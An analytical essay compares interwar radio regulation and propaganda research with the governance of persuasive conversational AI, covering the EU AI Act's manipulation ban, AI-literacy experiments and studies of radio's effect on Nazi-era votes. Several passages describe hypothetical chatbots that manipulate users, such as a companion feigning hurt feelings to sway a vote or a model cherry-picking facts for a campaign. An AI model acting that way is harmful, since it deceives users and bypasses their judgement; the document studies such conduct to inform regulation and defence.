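# Interwar radio regulation and the governance of AI persuasion

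## Radio between the wars and the ways governments organised it

Radio broadcasting sends sound from one transmitter to anyone within range who owns a receiver. Regular services began around 1920, and by 1939 most households in the United States, Britain and Germany had a set. No earlier medium had let one person speak to millions of people at once in their own homes, and governments had to decide quickly who could use it and on what terms. Some licensed private companies, some set up public corporations, and some ran the stations themselves. Governments left a long record of trying to stop others from manipulating the public by radio, and of doing it themselves. That record is relevant to the newer problem of AI systems that talk with people one at a time and can change what they think.

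### How broadcasting worked

A microphone turns sound into a weak electric current that rises and falls with the voice. The transmitter produces a second current, which alternates hundreds of thousands of times a second or more, and varies the strength of that current in step with the current from the microphone. An aerial radiates the result as a radio wave. The number of alternations per second is the station's frequency, measured in kilohertz (thousands per second).

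At the other end, the listener's aerial picks up every station in range at once. Turning the dial adjusts a circuit so that it responds mainly to one frequency. A detector then removes the fast alternation and leaves the voice. The cheapest early receivers, crystal sets, needed no battery but could drive only headphones. Later sets used valves (vacuum tubes) to amplify the signal, so a whole family could listen through a loudspeaker. Range depended largely on the transmitter's power. According to the German Post Ministry's *Unterhaltungsrundfunk in Deutschland* (1926), a 1.5-kilowatt transmitter reached up to about 150 kilometres, and a 10-kilowatt transmitter reached 400 to 500.

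When two stations broadcast on the same frequency, a radio can't separate them and the listener hears both. If the frequencies differ slightly, the listener hears a whistle on top of the programme. At night the upper atmosphere reflects the signals back to the ground far away, so a station could spoil reception in places too distant to make out its programmes. American stations were spaced ten kilohertz apart between 550 and 1,500 kilohertz, which made 96 channels, and the United States left six of them to Canada. By 1927, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, 732 stations were trying to use the remaining 90. Congress created a Federal Radio Commission that year. The commission gave the same channel to stations far apart, fixed their power and staggered their hours, which kept all but about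 150 of them on the air. Spectrum scarcity, the limit on how many stations can transmit in one area without interfering with each other, later became the usual legal argument for licensing.

An extra listener cost the station nothing, because it broadcast the same signal whether ten sets or ten million were switched on. Listeners' sets had no transmitters, so people at home could turn the dial, switch off or write a letter, but could not interrupt.

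This one-way arrangement was the result of law as well as engineering. Mathis (2024), in *The Long Road to Entertainment Radio Broadcasting in Germany*, notes that Guglielmo Marconi, the pioneer of wireless telegraphy, used radio to send messages from one point to another, and that military users saw it as a fault that anyone could pick up the signal. American amateurs used radio to talk to each other. In 1917, 13,581 of them had licences and, by one estimate Mathis cites, there were also well over 150,000 unlicensed stations. Cawte (1996) recounts in *Making Radio into a Tool for War* that Congress had already confined amateur transmission to short wavelengths, which experts then regarded as useless. German law went further and required state permission even to receive.

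### Why governments took alarm

The First World War had given propaganda a fearsome reputation. According to the historian Nicholas Cull in *From World Wars to the Digital Age*, the Allies claimed that it had helped them win, and the defeated powers felt that it had helped them lose. Both had reasons to exaggerate, because propaganda's supposed power flattered the winners and let the losers explain their defeat without blaming their armies. The belief influenced policy in the 1920s whether or not it was true, because the people who wrote the rules held it.

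Revolution was a more concrete worry. In the summer of 1917 Lenin sent radio messages to the socialists of all countries, and after taking power he sent another to the peoples of the warring states. According to Mathis, these messages made European governments deeply mistrustful of uncontrolled wireless. Germany had its own scare on 9 November 1918, when the Berlin workers' and soldiers' council took over the country's main news agency and, on the Russian model, sent a wireless message "To All". The army had trained about 20,000 soldiers as radio operators, who had nothing to do once the war ended, and the German Post did not regain control of the whole wireless service until the autumn of 1919.

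Hans Bredow, the official who had managed that recovery, then ran wireless policy at the Post Ministry. In June 1922 he wrote in an internal note that broadcasting was "undesirable in some respects" but that Germany could not entirely prevent it, so the authorities would have to control it from the outset and avoid what had happened in the United States. Private reception stayed illegal until 1923. In August of that year, during the hyperinflation, an engineering student was fined three million marks for building and using a receiver.

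It is unclear how much of this came from fear of revolution. The editors' introduction to Großmann's *The Radio Critic* (1926) attributes the German ban to fear that plotters would send coup plans by radio, and Schirn's *Listening to the most delightful things* likewise describes an Interior Ministry worried about subversives. But the ban rested on an 1892 telegraph law that the state had extended to wireless in 1908, a decade before the revolution. Bredow also planned a paid news service for newspapers and businesses, and at first had no interest in entertaining the public. Most likely, fear of revolution gave the state a strong reason to keep the postal monopoly it already had.

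French postal officials disliked that broadcasts crossed national borders. In the United States, the immediate problem was interference, and station owners themselves asked for a regulator.

By the late 1930s, concern about radio had shifted from plotters to governments. For *The Political Use of the Radio* (1939), Grandin spent more than a year listening to stations from over a dozen countries. He thought radio differed from the press because it reached people who could not read, crossed frontiers where officials stopped newspapers, and sounded more personal than print. Dictators also thought radio was powerful, and they welcomed it. Eugen Hadamovsky, the Nazi director of broadcasting, opened the radio chapter of *Propaganda and National Power* (1933) with a saying of Mussolini's that technology had never given government a more powerful instrument. Neither account establishes how many minds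 radio changed, since Grandin was describing its reach and manner and Hadamovsky was promoting his own department.

### How fast radio spread

| | About 1925 | 1933 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: households with a radio | 2.75 million | 19.25 million | 27.5 million |
| Britain: receiving licences | 1.65 million (15 per 100 households) | 5.97 million (48 per 100) | 8.89 million (71 per 100) |
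| Germany: registered sets | 1.02 million | 4.56 million (25% of households) | 11.32 million (57% of households) |

The American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*. According to APM Reports (2014), just over 40% of American households owned a radio in 1930 and 83% did in 1940. The British figures come from Pegg's *British Radio Broadcasting and its Audience 1918-1939* (1979), which uses the Post Office's year-end licence returns. The German figures for 1933 and 1939 come from German History in Documents and Images' *Radio Use in Germany, 1929-1941*, and the earliest German figure is the Post Ministry's count for 1 January 1926.

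When Hitler became chancellor in 1933, three in four German households had no radio. The Nazi government worked hard to sell cheap receivers, but up to the war the share of households with a radio remained well below that in Britain, which had a public broadcasting corporation and charged listeners an annual fee.

None of these counts equals the number of listeners. Some people listened without a licence, and the Postmaster General told the House of Commons that the authorities had prosecuted 5,805 people for this in twelve months (Hansard, 1939). Others listened in cafés, factories or public squares, especially in the dictatorships. Ownership was also uneven. In 1930, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience*, half of urban American families owned a receiver but only 21% of farm families did, and the share of homes with one ranged from 63% in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi.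 Pegg calculates that about 13.5 million people in the United Kingdom still had no set at home in 1939. The reasons included expense and poor reception in the north and west.

People who had radio used it heavily. A consulting firm working for the network NBC interviewed some 18,000 American families in 1928, and again in 1929–30. It found that 80% listened daily, for about two and a half hours, and that nearly three quarters of the audience kept mostly to one or two favourite stations. Time's *Radio Who Listens* reported that around 1940 statisticians at the rival network CBS, working for an advertiser, estimated daily use at 5.1 hours in the homes that tuned in and the national audience at 70 million a day. Broadcasters had an interest in high figures, but the 5.1-hour figure agrees with the museum's account of the late 1930s.

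### Who owned the stations, who paid and who decided

Tworek's *The Savior of the Nation?* compares the United States, Germany and Britain and finds surprising parallels in the 1920s, both in institutions and in attitudes to radio. Political and cultural differences then made their radio systems very different by the end of the 1930s. The technology was much the same everywhere, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between the systems in the table, which describes each in its settled interwar form.

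| System | Owner | Funding | Control of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private companies with temporary federal licences | Advertising | Station owners and sponsors; the regulator could refuse to renew a licence |
| Britain | The BBC, a public corporation from 1927 | Annual licence fee on receivers | The BBC, with reserve powers for ministers |
| Canada | A public broadcaster from 1932, alongside private stations | Licence fee and advertising | Each broadcaster, under rules that the public one set for all |
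| Weimar Germany | Regional companies with private investors and a state majority; the Post ran the transmitters | Licence fee on receivers | The companies, under political supervision by the state |
| Soviet Union | The state | State funds and listeners' fees | A state commission attached to the government |

Nobody planned the American system. A contemporary count quoted by Mathis shows stations increasing from 28 in January 1922 to 539 that October. Their owners were electrical firms, department stores, newspapers, colleges and churches. Listeners paid for their sets but not for the programmes, so stations needed another source of income. Companies with goods to sell gradually provided it by buying airtime, which also gave them a say in what people heard.

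In Britain the Post Office controlled wireless under an Act of 1904. It had few frequencies and did not want a handful of manufacturers to hold them permanently, so it invited the leading firms to form one consortium, the British Broadcasting Company, which began broadcasting in November 1922. The firms expected to make money by selling receivers. A royal charter turned the company into a public corporation in 1927. Its licence let the government intervene, though Cawte reports that successive governments preferred to hold that power in reserve.

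Powerful American stations reached most Canadians, and a purely commercial Canadian system looked likely to become a branch of the American one. Parliament set up a public broadcaster in 1932 and replaced it with the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation in 1936. Private stations survived throughout, supervised by the public broadcaster, which also competed with them for listeners.

Germany's regional broadcasting companies had private shareholders, but private owners held neither the transmitters nor a majority of the shares. Their service was supposed to be neutral and unpolitical from the start.

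Soviet broadcasting also differed in how people received it. Relatively few owned a receiver, and most listened through loudspeakers in apartments, factories, clubs and barracks. Grandin gives 213,000 receiving points in 1927 and 3,760,400 in 1936. Many were connected by cable to a local exchange, where staff picked up the programme and passed it on. A wired loudspeaker had no dial, so whoever ran the exchange decided what it played. Relay exchanges in democratic Britain worked the same way, and listeners could subscribe to them to avoid the cost of a set.

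Many countries did not fit neatly into any of these patterns. About half of French stations were private and funded by advertising, but the state could revoke their licences, and an official checked their news before it was broadcast. In the Netherlands, five associations with very different outlooks co-owned two transmitters with the government and were funded by their members' payments. Ownership was therefore a poor guide to who controlled the programmes. It was often more useful to know who could withdraw a station's licence or funding, and whether they had ever done so.

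### Conversational AI and the question for the comparison

Conversational AI is a language model that answers people in dialogue, such as a chatbot or an automated canvasser that contacts voters. The developer trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The deployer builds it into a product and adds instructions. A political campaign might rent access to a model and tell it to argue for a candidate. The user talks with the model and, unlike a radio listener, can object, ask for evidence or change the subject. One company may be both developer and deployer. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter, and then have little control over what others do with them. So no single party is in the position of a radio station owner, who had a known transmitter and a licence that could be taken away. Cull compares radio's first audiences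 to people who now encounter AI deepfakes, arguing that neither had any defence ready. Whether or not listeners in the 1920s were that defenceless, their governments acted as if they were, using licences, rules on content and public ownership. The question is which of those tools would curb manipulation by conversational AI, and which would mostly give the government of the day a new way to manipulate people.

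## Propaganda, persuasion and manipulation

A government has to define manipulation before it can curb it. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not the methods are fair. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Propaganda is organised, one-sided communication meant to move a large public towards the sender's ends, and a single broadcast can combine rational persuasion with manipulation. Most interwar writers on propaganda did not try to separate the two.

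### What interwar writers meant by propaganda

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell, in *The Theory of Political Propaganda* (1927), defined propaganda as "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". He used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act, and "significant symbol" to mean anything with a shared meaning, such as a flag, a slogan or the name of an enemy. "Manipulation" here means only handling, and the definition applies whether or not the message is true. It covers a campaign to vaccinate children as well as a campaign for war.

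In 1928 Edward Bernays, a New York publicity agent, defined propaganda as a "consistent, enduring effort to create or shape events" to influence how the public relates to a business, an idea or a group. He sold the deliberate manipulation of mass opinion as a service and considered it a normal part of democratic life.

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American educational body, used an equally broad definition: any expression of opinion or action that people deliberately design to influence others towards ends fixed in advance. But it also tried to show how the influence worked. In the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), it blamed seven common devices, which fool people by appealing to their emotions. Propaganda Critic's *What is Propaganda Analysis?*, a page on a website modelled on the Institute's work, lists them:

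- Name-calling: giving a person or idea a bad label so that people reject it without looking at the evidence.
- Glittering generality: attaching a fine word, such as "freedom", so that people approve without looking.
- Transfer: borrowing the prestige of something people already respect, such as a church.
- Testimonial: getting an admired person to endorse the idea, or a hated one to oppose it.
- Plain folks: posing as an ordinary person like the audience.
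- Card stacking: selecting facts, or falsehoods, to make the best or worst possible case.
- Band wagon: telling people that everyone else has already joined.

Card stacking is the hardest propaganda technique to catch. An attentive listener can recognize name-calling from the speech alone, but to notice what a speaker has left out, the listener has to know the subject already or look it up.

### Definitions written for AI

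The interwar writers had not distinguished persuasion from manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tried to do so in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to shape these by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

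On this account, manipulation requires neither a lie nor a bad result. Making someone feel guilty, for example, may get them to act without giving them any false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion, which only manipulation causes, and harm from its outcome, which honest argument can also cause. They admit that the line between manipulation and honest argument is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good research on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

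The European Union has put a related idea into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's network regulator. The ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
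3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so heavy, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

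The ban is broad in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it can cover a chatbot that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data. Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt its developer. National security uses, however, fall outside the Act.

The ban is narrow because of its harm threshold. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that wider harm to society may add to these. Its examples include suicide, injury, fraud and incitement to violence. They do not include a changed vote, although the Commission names elections as a sensitive setting where false information from a chatbot could have serious consequences.

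### Four test cases

The table gives the likely verdict on four cases. The last column assumes that an AI system delivered the message.

| Case | Propaganda in the interwar sense? | Rational or manipulative? | Caught by the EU ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Roosevelt fireside chat | Yes | Mostly rational | No |
| A demagogue's sermon built on true facts | Yes | Manipulative | Only if serious harm is likely |
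| A chatbot giving accurate evidence for one side | Yes, by card stacking | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| A companion chatbot that trades on affection | Often not | Manipulative | Only if serious harm is likely |

President Franklin Roosevelt gave his first fireside chat on 12 March 1933, during a panic that had closed the country's banks. He explained that banks lend out most of what people deposit and so cannot repay everyone at once. Then he described how the banks would reopen and asked listeners to trust them with their money again. The talk was propaganda by any of the interwar definitions, since he planned it, aimed it at the whole public and wanted a particular result. He also used the plain folks device, addressing his listeners as friends. He gave them reasons they could follow, but they had to take on trust his assurance that reopened banks would be safe. If the banks had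 failed a week later, the talk would look like a deception that cost people their savings.

Suppose a radio priest reads out true figures for farm foreclosures, then the names of several Jewish bankers, without adding anything else. The example is modelled on Charles Coughlin, the Detroit priest with a national radio following, though his real broadcasts were less careful. An official checking the script for false statements would find none, because the listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this scapegoating, which they place among the mechanisms most likely to do harm. If a chatbot said the same things, whether the EU ban applied would depend on what harm was likely to follow. The Commission counts incitement to violence against minorities as significant harm, but resentment without violence might not qualify.

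A chatbot that gives accurate evidence for only one side is harder to classify. A campaign might rent a model and tell it to give voters only true statements that favour its candidate. It would have good reason to, since experiments have found that dense information is especially persuasive. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this looks like rational persuasion, because the voter gets relevant facts from trustworthy evidence. But the same paper lists cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can be manipulative, as a way of altering the setting in which people choose. Its definitions don't settle how much of the other side a speaker must include.

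EU law gives regulators slightly more grounds to act. The European Commission cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The Commission also expects lawful persuasion to be open about the AI system's objectives. But it would be very difficult for a regulator to show, as required, that the chatbot had appreciably impaired voters' ability to decide and that voting differently had caused significant harm. Human canvassers also legally present one side's best facts, the main difference being that people usually know which side a canvasser is on.

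Companion chatbots fit Lasswell's definition badly, because he was writing about collective attitudes and a companion talks to one person in private. They fit the idea of manipulation much better. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no feelings or bonds, so an expression of affection from one always risks deceiving the user. The Commission discusses two kinds of companion app that share much of their technique, and reaches opposite results. An app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with suicidal behaviour as a possible consequence, may fall under the ban. An app that uses a human-like manner to keep people engaged does not, if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

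If an AI companion told a lonely user that voting for the other candidate would hurt its feelings, most people would call that manipulation, but it would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a). The harm threshold therefore allows clear manipulation as well as borderline cases when the result is political and nobody loses money or gets hurt.

### What happens if the definition is wider

One fix would be to drop the harm threshold and treat misleading omission as manipulation. The law would then cover the one-sided chatbot, but also campaign speeches and charity appeals written with AI. An enforcer would have to rule on which missing facts mattered. On taxes or immigration, much of the disagreement between parties is about which facts matter, so the enforcer would be deciding whose advocacy was honest.

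The Institute ran into a mild version of this problem as soon as it opened. In October 1937 a Washington Post editorial approved of its democratic principles but said that they implied a bias, which made the Institute a propaganda agency too. The Institute replied with a letter, and it had no power to punish anyone. The problem is more serious when a regulator can fine a company 7% of its turnover, particularly if ministers can choose the regulator.

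This is a good reason to keep the ban on manipulation narrow, but not necessarily as narrow as it is. A legislature could forbid specific techniques in political persuasion, such as feigning affection to win a vote, whether or not they caused harm. Officials could enforce such a ban without judging the political evidence. In a similar spirit, the EU's separate regulation on targeted political advertising already requires disclosure and, for online targeting, explicit consent to the use of personal data. These duties concern who is speaking and how they chose their audience, so officials can check them without deciding who is right.

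### Teaching people to spot it

Clyde Miller, who founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, told a New York audience in 1939 that propaganda could be suppressed, answered with counter-propaganda, or analysed. He argued that suppression was undemocratic and unconstitutional, and that counter-propaganda often deepened divisions. Analysis did not require a legal definition of propaganda, because it did not involve punishing anyone.

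*Fighting disinformation with media literacy—in 1939* (2018), a history by Anya Schiffrin in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how he went about it. The department store owner Edward Filene gave him $10,000 to start, and a staff of seven worked from Teachers College at Columbia University. About 10,000 subscribers paid two dollars a year for their bulletin, which analysed the techniques used on all sides of a subject in the news and listed further reading. In their analyses of speeches, including a book on Coughlin's broadcasts, they printed a small symbol beside each phrase to mark the device in use. They also supplied teaching materials to schools, and by the late 1930s a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's methods.

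Those figures measure reach, not whether the children became harder to fool. Schiffrin concedes that it is very hard to prove that media literacy works.

Critics worried that pupils who learned to find tricks everywhere would end up believing nothing. The Institute asserted in its teaching guides that critical thinking by its nature "will not build attitudes of cynicism and defeatism". But the critics had some grounds for worry, because honest speakers use most of the devices on the list. A pupil could correctly mark "plain folks" beside Roosevelt's opening words and learn nothing about whether the banks were safe. Miller's "ABCs of propaganda analysis" were better for that, though slower than spotting a device. People using them worked out what the propagandist wanted, examined their own reactions and then looked for the facts.

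The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war. It explained in its farewell bulletin that people could easily misunderstand dispassionate analysis of "good" and "bad" propaganda in an emergency, and that opponents of the government's efforts could misuse it. The Institute was also short of money, and critics had attacked its work as un-American. In 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee called it a Communist front. Teaching people to analyse propaganda avoids giving the state a new power, but the Institute's end suggests that such teaching still depends on the state's tolerance. An organisation that examines all propaganda alike will eventually examine its own government's, and the Institute's directors preferred to suspend their work rather than do so in wartime.

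### Trials of warnings and training

Psychologists later tested the idea. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. By analogy with vaccines, it holds that people who meet a weakened form of an argument build defences against the full version. A meta-analysis in 2010 found that the protection can extend to arguments people had not met in weakened form. More recently, researchers bought advertising slots on YouTube and showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques Miller would have recognised, such as scapegoating and false dichotomies.

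The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from two experiments on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Participants talked with a model that had been instructed to change their political views. In one experiment GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

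The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Also telling them which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. The 48% figure may slightly overstate the effect. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with an average shift of about 8 without a warning. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so one can't be divided by the other, but the size of the effect is less certain than the percentage suggests.

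Trust in AI generally did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the charge of cynicism. But participants answered right after the conversation, so the trials can't show whether the protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand also left open whether a warned person would discount good advice from an AI system as readily as one-sided advice.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson in a smaller trial of 274 people. Some participants played the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between answers, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. They then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the trained group. The share of people persuaded would fall by less than that.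 If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

Fewer trained people gave in to the dubious request for money, but fewer gave to the charity as well. The Institute's critics would have predicted this. But among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones and less to the chatbot with no cause. They may have been telling the two apart, but these subgroups are too small to be sure.

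Fan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reliably reduce its influence. In their trials, Orchinik and Rand warned people that the machine might be trying to persuade them, which such a label leaves out. But a campaign that has paid for a persuasive chatbot has no reason to begin with that warning, so either the law would have to require it or voters would have to learn of the risk elsewhere.

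## How far radio changed votes and behaviour

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told visitors to the Berlin radio exhibition in August 1933 that without radio his party could not have taken power or used it as it had. American social scientists soon came to nearly the opposite view of mass persuasion. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters through a presidential campaign and found that months of political messages mostly strengthened their existing opinions. The belief that mass communication had "minimal effects" dominated research for decades, according to *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009).

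Goebbels was praising his own work, and the early surveys could not easily separate the effect of a campaign from the habits of the people who chose to follow it. More recently, economists have compared places that could receive a station with similar places that could not. Their results fall between the two views.

### The War of the Worlds

The panic over Orson Welles's radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, the best-known evidence for radio's power, mostly did not happen. CBS broadcast the play on 30 October 1938, presenting a Martian landing in New Jersey partly as a series of news bulletins. The next day's newspapers described terror across the country.

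Few Americans heard the 1938 radio broadcast of "The War of the Worlds". The ratings firm C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and about 2% said they had the programme on. A popular comedy show was on NBC at the same time. The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate in 2013 that newspapers exaggerated the fright, partly because radio was taking their advertising.

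The psychologist Hadley Cantril's figures gave academic credibility to the story that the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast caused a panic. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) he estimated that six million people heard the play, that 28% of them took it for news, and that 70% of those, or about 1.2 million, were frightened or disturbed. He took the percentages from a poll held some six weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported the panic, and "disturbed" could describe reactions much milder than fleeing the house. The play clearly deceived some listeners, who telephoned the police or their relatives, but even by Cantril's count most of the audience knew it was not news. The episode is little evidence of whether radio could change a vote.

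### Comparing places with and without reception

Radio's effect on listeners is hard to measure because people choose what to hear. If a priest's listeners disliked the president more than their neighbours did, the priest may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already disliked the president. Comparing towns near a transmitter with distant ones does not solve the problem, since most transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway.

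Hills offer a way out. A ridge between a transmitter and a town weakens the signal there, and the ridge has nothing to do with the town's politics. The economist Benjamin Olken pioneered this approach in a 2009 study of Indonesian villages. Wang (2020), in *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, a dissertation on American media, applied it to the 1930s in roughly these steps:

1. Find out where each transmitter stood, how high it was, and its power and frequency.
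2. Predict the signal in every county with the Irregular Terrain Model, a program that American government engineers developed in the 1960s. It accounts for the hills along the way.
3. Repeat the calculation for a perfectly smooth earth, which leaves only the effect of distance and transmitter power.
4. Compare counties that have the same smooth-earth signal but different real signals, allowing for differences in population, work, past votes and the county's own terrain.
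5. Check whether the signal also "predicts" votes that people cast before the broadcasts began. If it does, the counties differed all along.

This gives the difference in votes between places with good and bad reception. To compare one medium with another, researchers also need to know how many people the message reached and how many of them were still open to persuasion. The persuasion rate combines these. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moves to the intended behaviour:

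f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate.
- yT is the share of people who do what the message asks in the treatment group, here the places with reception.
- yC is the same share in the control group, the places without reception.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who hear the message.
- y0 is the share who would have done it if nobody had heard the message.

Suppose 30% of voters listen to a party's station where there is reception, and nobody does elsewhere. The party wins 43% of the vote with reception and 40% without it. The persuasion rate is 0.03/0.30 × 1/0.60, or about 17%. In a town of 1,000 voters with reception, 300 listen, and 120 of them would have voted for the party anyway. The station persuades 30 of the other 180.

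A high persuasion rate can go with a small effect on the result. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of leaflets that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of eligible voters received a leaflet, and 80% would have voted anyway, the leaflets persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

When a broadcaster wants people to desert a candidate, the people left to persuade are that candidate's supporters, so their share replaces 1 − y0. The formula also assumes that who hears the message is random and that the rate is the same for everyone. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that without stronger conditions the usual measure does not give the true rate for any particular group, so it works best as a rough scale for comparison.

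### German radio before and after January 1933

Germany is an unusually good test because the political message on radio reversed within weeks while the transmitters stayed in place. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) dated the changes by compiling a list of politicians' radio appearances. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and stations carried no campaign material before the 1928 election. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against war reparations, and the government used radio to oppose it. From then on political broadcasts favoured the government.

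In the 1930 German election campaign, all the major parties got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. The Nazis spoke on the radio three times before the July 1932 election, while the government appeared 16 times, and not at all before the November election. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he inherited a radio system that his predecessors had already centralised. He had never spoken on the air before, but he did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election, while the opposition parties lost all access.

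Adena and colleagues matched radio signal strength in more than 900 districts with the results of five parliamentary elections between 1928 and March 1933. They also had local counts of radio subscriptions for three of those years. Much of Germany is too flat for the hill method to work alone, so they relied on distance from transmitters as well. To make up for this, they compared districts within the same region and allowed for population, occupations, unemployment, earlier votes and distance to the nearest large city.

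They found that radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2% in September 1930, and 41.0% instead of 43.9% in March 1933. In 1933, each extra percentage point of households expected to subscribe, given the signal, was associated with 0.128 points more for the Nazis. Multiplying that by the average district's expected subscription rate of 22.8% gives the 2.9-point difference.

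Even the worst-served district had more than four radio subscriptions per 100 households in 1931, so the estimates for a Germany without radio extrapolate beyond the observed data. They are also based on the assumption that the parties would not have made up for the loss of radio with more posters, newspapers and rallies.

The 2.9 points were about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933. The Nazis and their nationalist partners together won just under 52%, so radio may have given them their majority, if those votes would otherwise have gone to other parties. But Hitler already controlled the police, had suspended civil liberties and had arrested the Communist leaders, so falling short of a majority would probably not have removed him.

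These estimates are less trustworthy if districts with good reception also differed in other ways. Signal strength was not significantly related to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still unpolitical. When Adena and colleagues used signal strength from a single year throughout, its relation to changes in the Nazi vote still went from negative in 1930 to positive in 1933. A permanent difference between districts could not easily explain that shift. Districts with good reception may still have been slower to turn to the Nazis and then caught up for reasons unrelated to radio, though the comparisons account for the most obvious of these.

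Assuming that four voters listened on each subscription, Adena and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi ones in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It also had a harder task because it needed votes for one party, whereas listeners could follow the government's advice by voting for any moderate party or staying at home.

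Hitler's appearances in person seem to have had even less effect. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared changes in the vote in places where he gave public speeches between 1927 and 1933 with changes in similar places where he did not. The speeches had a negligible effect on the party's results, except in the presidential run-off of April 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. The comparison may miss some of his influence, because newspapers also reported the speeches in towns he never visited. Still, if his speeches had been as persuasive as legend has it, some effect should have appeared in the places where people heard them directly.

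### Where Nazi propaganda backfired

Elections after March 1933 are not a reliable measure of support, so Adena and colleagues looked at party membership instead. More people joined the Nazi party where the radio signal was stronger, and the researchers attribute 58% of those who joined in the first months of Nazi control to radio. That share seems high, because many Germans had practical reasons to join once the party was in power. A broadcast could speed up that decision without changing anyone's convictions.

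For the later 1930s, they measured popular antisemitism by the number of letters that residents of a city sent to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported up to 1942. They treat deportations as a sign of local hostility because many cases began with a denunciation by neighbours. They compared cities whose radio signals differed in strength by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between average reception and reception better than in five out of six cities. The stronger signal was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. It had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials organised.

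These averages combine opposite effects. Adena and colleagues measured old prejudice by whether a city's people had attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In cities with such a pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no pogrom, the same increase in signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it.

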